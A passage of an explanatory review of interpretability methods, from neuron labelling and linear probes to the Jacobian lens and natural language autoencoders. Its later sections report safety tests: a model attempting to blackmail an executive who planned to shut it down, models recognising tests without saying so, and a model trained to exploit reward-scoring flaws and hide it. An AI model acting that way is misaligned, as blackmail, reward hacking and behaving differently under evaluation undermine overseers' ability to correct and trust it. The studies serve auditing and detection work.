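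This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could add one concept at one time and an unrelated one at another and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test. Still, the results together make it hard to maintain that neurons are generally unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation about as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders, and that around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

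Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and critics doubt that readable neurons will explain complex ones. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models; Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch; and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that it is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

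inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on part of this problem by repeating Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those had a clear one-line label, nobody could read 286,000 lines to find out why a model chose one word. Explaining a particular choice may take far fewer neurons than keeping all of the model's predictions intact, as the result on verbs suggests, but a plan or a deception might not be so compact.

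Test results also depend on the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what Goodfire tested its descriptions on and suggests harder material, including gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Labels are most likely to fail in situations nobody has seen before, which is also where they are most useful.

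Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 2.3 million neurons write to a stream of 8,192 numbers. At most 8,192 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. An engineer could avoid much of this overlap by rerunning the model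 and recording its neurons, but this isn't possible with only a saved residual stream or KV cache.

### Training networks that are easier to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle during training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

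They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the one in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position. The circuit still did the task when the researchers froze everything else at its average value, and the model did the task badly when they removed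 only the circuit.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible label would be, because they used it to find a failure they had not seen. However, they picked circuits that looked simple. They examined three by hand, and each took about a day of work.

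Single weights may also be readable in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest ordinary models have hundreds of billions or more. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best systems. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two at each layer, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. Those results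 are preliminary. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a member of the team says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

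## Reading the running state as words

Most questions about a network take far less work to answer than labelling every neuron would. To find out whether a model's activations record that the user is allergic to penicillin, for example, someone could train a detector for that single property. They could also use a lens, a fixed map that turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary.

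### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, a list of d numbers, w is a list of d learned numbers, and b is a single learned number. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To build an allergy probe, researchers would run the model on many conversations, some of which mention an allergy, and record h each time. They would adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for conversations that mention an allergy and close to 0 for the others, then test the probe on new conversations. To predict a quantity, they would leave out σ and fit w · h + b to the quantity.

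If a probe passes the test, the information is in the activations and simple arithmetic can extract it, but the model may not use it.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found a clear case of this with counting. They gave models a string of identical items, such as repeated letter "a"s separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Across 205 models, the typical limit for exact answers was about 50 items, and the highest was 627. They then trained linear probes at four depths in six open models to predict the count from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probes recovered the count at every depth in all six. In the early layers, the rounded prediction was correct 69 to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

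They then changed that activation along the probe's direction so that the probe would read a different count, but the model's answer almost never changed. When they replaced the whole final-layer activation with one from a prompt with a different count, the first token of the answer changed to match, even if they restored the probe's original reading. The probe had found a real record of the count, but the answer depended on something else in the activation.

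Shifting the count at the positions of all the items, from the middle layers onward, had more effect. In three of the six models, shifting it by ten moved the answer by two to five. In the other three, the answer didn't change, although the probes could read the count just as well.

Probes can also detect something the model gets wrong. When a string was too long for a model to count, the probe's reading in the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count, though more slowly than for shorter strings, while the reading in the last layer fell.

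The choice of layer matters for facts too. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models 2,256 questions whose answers recur across the set, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer, Rana averaged the activations from the questions the model had answered that way, then identified the model's answer to a new question by finding the average closest to the activations for that question. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other models showed a similar jump, between 47 and 71% of the way through the network.

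For questions the model got wrong, Rana also moved the activations from the average for the wrong answer toward the average for the right one. Late in the network this corrected 83 to 97% of the errors. Before the jump it corrected at most 1%, even though the answer could already be read more often than chance. The averages also followed the answer the model gave, whether or not it was true, so reading "Argentina" from an activation shows what the model is about to answer, not where the person is from.

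### The logit lens

A probe answers only the question its builders thought to ask, and they need labelled examples to build it. But every language model already contains a table that links activations to words, namely the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that matrix to an earlier layer:

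logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at the layer of interest. The function norm rescales it to a standard size, as the model does before its output. W_U is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

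This works well in late layers, because the remaining layers add little. In early layers, the residual stream has the same number of entries, but the network may use different directions for the same concepts. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the output matrix links the direction (1, 0) to "spider" and (0, 1) to "been". If an early layer stores the idea of a spider as (0, 1), and later layers rotate it to (1, 0), applying the logit lens to that early layer will give "been".

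The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) shows the problem in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives words such as "been", "not" and "a", which could follow the prompt but are unrelated to spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the changes of direction between layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they estimated one matrix:

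J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)]

In this formula, h(t) is the residual stream at token position t in the layer of interest, and h_final(t′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same or a later position t′. The fraction is a Jacobian, a d × d table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number at the end changes as the j-th number in the earlier layer changes. E is the average over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the texts that models train on.

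To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J before applying the output matrix:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In the two-number example, J would be the matrix for the 90-degree turn. It would carry (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the readout would be "spider". If J changes nothing, the formula is the same as for the logit lens.

The averaging separates the words an activation generally makes a model more likely to use from those it promotes only in a particular text. Suppose researchers nudge an activation in the direction for spiders in each of the 1,000 texts, most of which have nothing to do with spiders. In a text containing a question about legs, the nudge may strongly raise the score for "eight". If it raises that score by 5 in ten of the texts and has no effect in the rest, the average increase is only 0.05. If it raises the score for "spider" by only 1, but does so in 400 texts,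 the average increase is 0.4. Effects that depend on one particular question mostly disappear, while the general tendency to mention spiders remains.

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this makes it skip the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to get from a description of Mars to the colour red, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward (they number layers by percentage of the model's depth). The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* reports that the J-lens gave "Spiders" at layer 21, well before the logit lens did, and then "legs" and "claws".

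The estimation takes a backward pass through the model for each of the d numbers in the stream, but it only has to happen once per model. After that, a reading takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. Even with 10 texts instead of 1,000, the J-lens recovered known intermediate steps better than the other two lenses.

### What the lens found in Claude

In every layer, the J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, the row of W_U J for that token. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

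In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were active at a typical position. This count comes from rebuilding activations one direction at a time until the next direction helped no more than a random one would. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain.

The top 25 words cover fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several words can describe one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the top 25 at any comma, counting all the middle layers, and only one or two were there in any single layer. But with an 80-word list from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals that the model hadn't reached yet. A readout containing "whale" therefore doesn't show that the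 text mentioned a whale.

Words in a readout can be by-products that play no part in the model's answer, as the count did in Dai and Fan's probes. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by swapping one concept for another. To replace Spanish (S) with French (F), they changed the activation to:

h′ = h + (c_S − c_F)(v_F − v_S)

Here v_S and v_F are the J-lens directions for the two words, and c_S and c_F are the amounts of each in the activation. The formula swaps the two amounts.

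They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never named the language, set it several tasks, and applied the swap.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
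| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence is inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers that required naming the language or inferring something from it, but barely changed the answers in the last two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so the readout alone can't show which answers depend on it.

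Other information appears in the J-space only when a task calls for it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a fixed-width text, it broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

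The swap also works on intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, but after a swap from "spider" to "ant" it answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time. On a wider range of facts about countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength.

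To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers built directions for hidden steps without using the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up roughly 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

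### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the direction for any word already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect the model's reasoning more than its ability to produce the answer.

The strongest version of this suppression reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with a hidden step to near zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It did about as well as before at judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and taking multiple-choice tests. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it didn't have to hold the written steps in its activations.

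Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. In the detailed results, however, suppressing the J-space sharply lowered scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with open answers, but barely affected scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The researchers say they cannot predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

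The researchers also used the lens to look for assessments that a model doesn't write down. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor returned fabricated search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them in its reply and made up other findings, but the readout at the fabricated text contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed those and similar words. In 71% of the ordinary runs, though, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

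### What the J-lens misses

The lens has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and someone has to notice that they belong together. A drug name that takes several tokens may not show up clearly, even if the model represents it as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues have methods for deriving directions for longer phrases, but they expect the methods could be improved.

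A list of words does not show how the words relate to each other. If the readout contained "allergy", "mother" and "antibiotic", a reader could not tell from those words whether the user or the user's mother has the allergy, or whether the model is about to recommend the drug or advise against it.

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know why. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that an average over so many later layers can't recover. In the last few layers, the readout mainly shows the next token. Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to a human reader.

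Most of the activity lies outside the J-space. Sparse autoencoders can find some of it, including features for grammar and bookkeeping that have no obvious name. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic through practice and then leave no sign in the J-space, just as the character count left none while the model was breaking lines. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such behaviour.

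### Attempts to repeat the results

Anthropic released code for the method. The public collection *Jacobian Lens* contains matrices that others have estimated for open models with that code. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets visitors try the spider question on a Qwen model.

*JLence* is the most detailed independent replication attempt on these smaller models. It used a Mac to test two Qwen and two Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and it reproduced five of the six findings it checked. On a question whose answer was Paris, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of the largest model, while the logit lens gave noise until layer 31. In the smallest model, however, the logit lens predicted the next token about as well as the J-lens in the middle layers.

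The finding that did not hold in these models was selectivity, the claim that the J-space affects some tasks and not others. Replacing Spanish with French changed the models' answer about the passage's language, as in Claude, but also made them continue the passage in French. In the largest model, suppressing the J-space reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but suppressing random directions reduced it by 31.8%. Replacing France with China in the same model also changed its answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing, so the direction labelled "France" apparently represented something closer to "European country".

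*JLence* attributes the failure to the size of the models. That is possible, but the suppression test on the largest model also differed from Anthropic's. It removed the same 40 directions from every activation, while Anthropic's test chose the active directions each time. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model.

Anthropic also invited outside reviews and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some findings on an open model. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space clearly captures something significant, whether or not it resembles a workspace in the brain. These results support using the J-lens to find intermediate steps in open models. But the evidence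 that tasks divide sharply into those that need the J-space and those that don't still comes mainly from Claude.

### The comparison with the brain

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace where all these systems can use it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped turn this into a theory about particular brain circuits.

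Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see a close match between the J-space and a global workspace in several respects. The J-space holds a small selection of what the model represents, the model can report it, and many parts of the network can use it. Multi-step reasoning depends on it, while practised skills mostly don't. They describe swapping the J-space's contents as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Anthropic added experiments to the study in response to their first draft.

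One of these additions concerned ignition, the sudden burst of widespread brain activity that occurs about a quarter of a second after a stimulus just strong enough to notice. With a slightly weaker stimulus, the activity fades. Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown such an all-or-nothing step in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. The activation followed the proportions smoothly in the early layers, but from about layer 38 it settled close to one country or the other. The commentary accepts this as evidence for a sharp transition but still says that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

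The two neuroscientists also thought that 25 active concepts was too many, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The later experiments with word lists brought the figure closer to the human one. When the model did arithmetic while keeping another concept active, its performance fell, as a person's would, but only moderately.

The brain and Claude also differ in design. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to rely partly on dedicated neurons with long connections, which an experimenter might be able to find and record. Claude has no such units, and its J-space is stored in the same numbers as everything else in the residual stream. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity that continue without input. A transformer lacks these loops, although having many layers and feeding each new token back in may serve partly the same function.

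In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of information just means having it in a workspace, so they conclude that Claude shows many of the ingredients of consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and Nanda, who was already uncertain, reports that the study did little to change that view. Even Dehaene and Naccache think that Claude's sense of self must be very different from a person's, because it has no body that feels pleasure or pain and, since its weights stay fixed, no lasting memory of its own past.

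## Reading the running state as sentences

A sentence can make clear who has the allergy, unlike a word list from the J-lens. Researchers have therefore trained language models, called verbalizers, to write sentences about the activations of other models. A verbalizer takes in an activation where it would normally take in a word, and produces ordinary text.

### Training on known answers

Nobody has a large collection of activations with correct descriptions attached. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) got around this by choosing the content themselves. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary message, ran the target model on the result and recorded its activations. They had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction, for example about the assistant's tone. They then inserted the activations into a copy of the target model and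 trained the copy to answer the questions as GPT had.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers whatever question a researcher types next to the activations. Its million or so training examples included the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and an exercise in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. The exercise needs no labelling, because the text itself supplies the answer. To insert an activation v, the researchers stretch or shrink it to the length of the oracle's own residual stream h at a placeholder token, and add the two:

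h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

They then tested the oracles on models unlike any in the training data. These included 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to drop hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal state.

The oracles were never trained to express doubt, so they often answer when they have little evidence. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle read a model's activations just before the model chose between answers A and B. The oracle scored 0.55 at predicting the choice, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

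The deeper difficulty is that researchers can write a training example only if they already know something about what the activation contains, usually because they put it in the prompt. They don't know the answers to the questions they most want to ask, such as whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. An oracle that does well on questions with known answers may or may not do well on these.

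A question also gives the oracle a cue. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* about oracles they trained. Those oracles' scores shifted by about 10% when the researchers reworded the questions. Their main method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses neither questions nor an answer key.

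### How the autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation h from a fixed layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network in most of the Claude versions, and writes a description z in four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off at that same layer, estimates h from the description alone. A learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the estimate AR(z).

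Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be if you always guessed h̄.

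The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression because it has a target, the true h. The verbalizer has no correct text to imitate, so in the open-model version it writes several descriptions of the same activation. Training scores each one by the reconstructor's error and makes the better ones more likely.

The loss doesn't require readable English. Gibberish would score equally well if the reconstructor could decode it, and some early runs did drift into garbled text while their scores rose. Copies of the target model also make a poor starting point, because they have never processed a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict the next token. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations,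 and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on the loss raises it to 0.6 to 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowers the score only a little, so most of the information does not depend on odd choices of wording.

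The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main phase of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Reading a single activation produces about 500 tokens of text, so it is impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Editing a rhyme

One way to test a description is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

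The researchers rewrote the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted:

Δ = AR(z_mouse) − AR(z_rabbit)

Neither reconstruction is exact, but they should share many of the same errors, which the subtraction removes. The researchers then added this difference to the real activation at the line break, with a number α setting the strength:

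h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line compared the character's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were muddled. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

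The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice, but object to calling it a belief. A record of the instructions, or a leaning toward one kind of answer, would respond to the same edit. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

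### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. But the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

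The descriptions presented the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

This is the most persuasive of the case studies, because the training data is independent evidence that anyone with access can read. An oracle would have been little help here, since nobody had thought to ask about the user's first language.

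### Unspoken awareness of tests

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Researchers can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. In a blackmail test like the one where the J-lens had shown "fake" and "fictional", Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

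To measure how often the model was aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its transcripts and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in the text it wrote.

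Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% on real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to this use of their data. In the paper's sample of 50 Claude Code sessions from inside the company, the method flagged 2, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

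The comparison with real traffic matters because the counting rule can easily flag transcripts by mistake. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned testing in one description in 200, about 22% of transcripts would contain at least one mistake among their 50 descriptions. The low rate on claude.ai shows that mistakes are much rarer than that in ordinary conversations, though they could be more common in text that looks like an exam. The rule can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than were flagged from the model's own words, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply that runs to thousands.

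The rate also changed as expected when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic, or pushed the activations toward or away from a direction associated with testing. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts, or of benchmark formatting, would pass all these checks too. So there is good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents something that separates tests from ordinary use, but it is less certain whether this amounts to a belief that it is being tested. A rate of 26% also doesn't mean the model is 26% sure.

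### Confabulation

Verbalizers make things up. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a passage explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave three different wrong names.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked descriptions against the original text. Claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. In the penicillin example, a reader could trust "the user reacted badly to a medicine" more than the name of the drug, although a doctor would need the name. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of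 several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

The training objective helps explain this. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor get close to the original state, so training does little to discourage such errors.

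The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's training went on, even though the reconstructions improved. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. In the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released, they judged more than 75% of claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. Their standard is strict because it counts claims as failures even when the text merely doesn't support them, and some of those claims may be about what the model expected to come next. Still, another model could use the same descriptions to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

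Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the problem by adding a short final training phase in which Claude checked the claims and rewarded true ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vaguely instead. Claude could check only claims about the text and its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalized.

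### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer is itself a language model that knows a great deal about the world, so its correct answers may come from its own knowledge rather than from the target model's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark that earlier papers had used as evidence for verbalizers. In a typical item, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary model that saw the text but no activations.

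| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbalizer (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The activations added nothing to the average score. The researchers also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the recovered text. This two-step method matched the trained verbalizer on most tasks. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the target's input and answering from information stored in its own weights.

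To separate the two sources, the researchers invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizers, which had not been trained on this material, answered none of the questions about it correctly. The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer had been trained on the invented people and the target had not. A faithful reading of the target should now have found nothing, but the trained verbalizer gave the "right" answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses could account for part of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but probably not for the higher figures.

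Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their more broadly trained oracles. They used made-up people with ordinary attributes in random combinations, so a name gave no clue to a favourite food. The prompt contained only the name, and the oracles had never seen the biographies. The oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly on open models, where an untrained copy answered about 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They therefore recover some of the target's knowledge, but only a small part, since the open models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly.

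The same doubt affects one of the autoencoder's best results. Anthropic's researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about flaws in the scoring systems that companies use to train models, and then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor with an autoencoder uncovered this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, and in under 3% without the autoencoder. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so its weights already held traces of the documents. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model was using that knowledge when it put chocolate in a recipe.

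### What the reconstruction test can settle

This criticism applies less strongly to the autoencoder. Its verbalizer is given no question and has to produce a description from which the reconstructor can recover one particular activation. A general remark from the verbalizer's own knowledge would not be enough. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 shows that the descriptions carry a good deal of information specific to the activation.

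That information could still be about the input alone. The target's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has read, and the reconstructor is made from the same weights. If the verbalizer copied out the text, the reconstructor could process it and produce nearly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see descriptions that quote the text, although a limit of under 500 tokens keeps the verbalizer from copying a long text in full.

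In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) had open models answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any working, and turned the activation just before the answer into a description. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 guess descriptions from the problem text alone. The best of ten guesses gave as good a reconstruction of the activation as the real description. When only one quantity in a problem changed, all three autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than using their average every time would have. Errors of that size can easily hide the details of a calculation.

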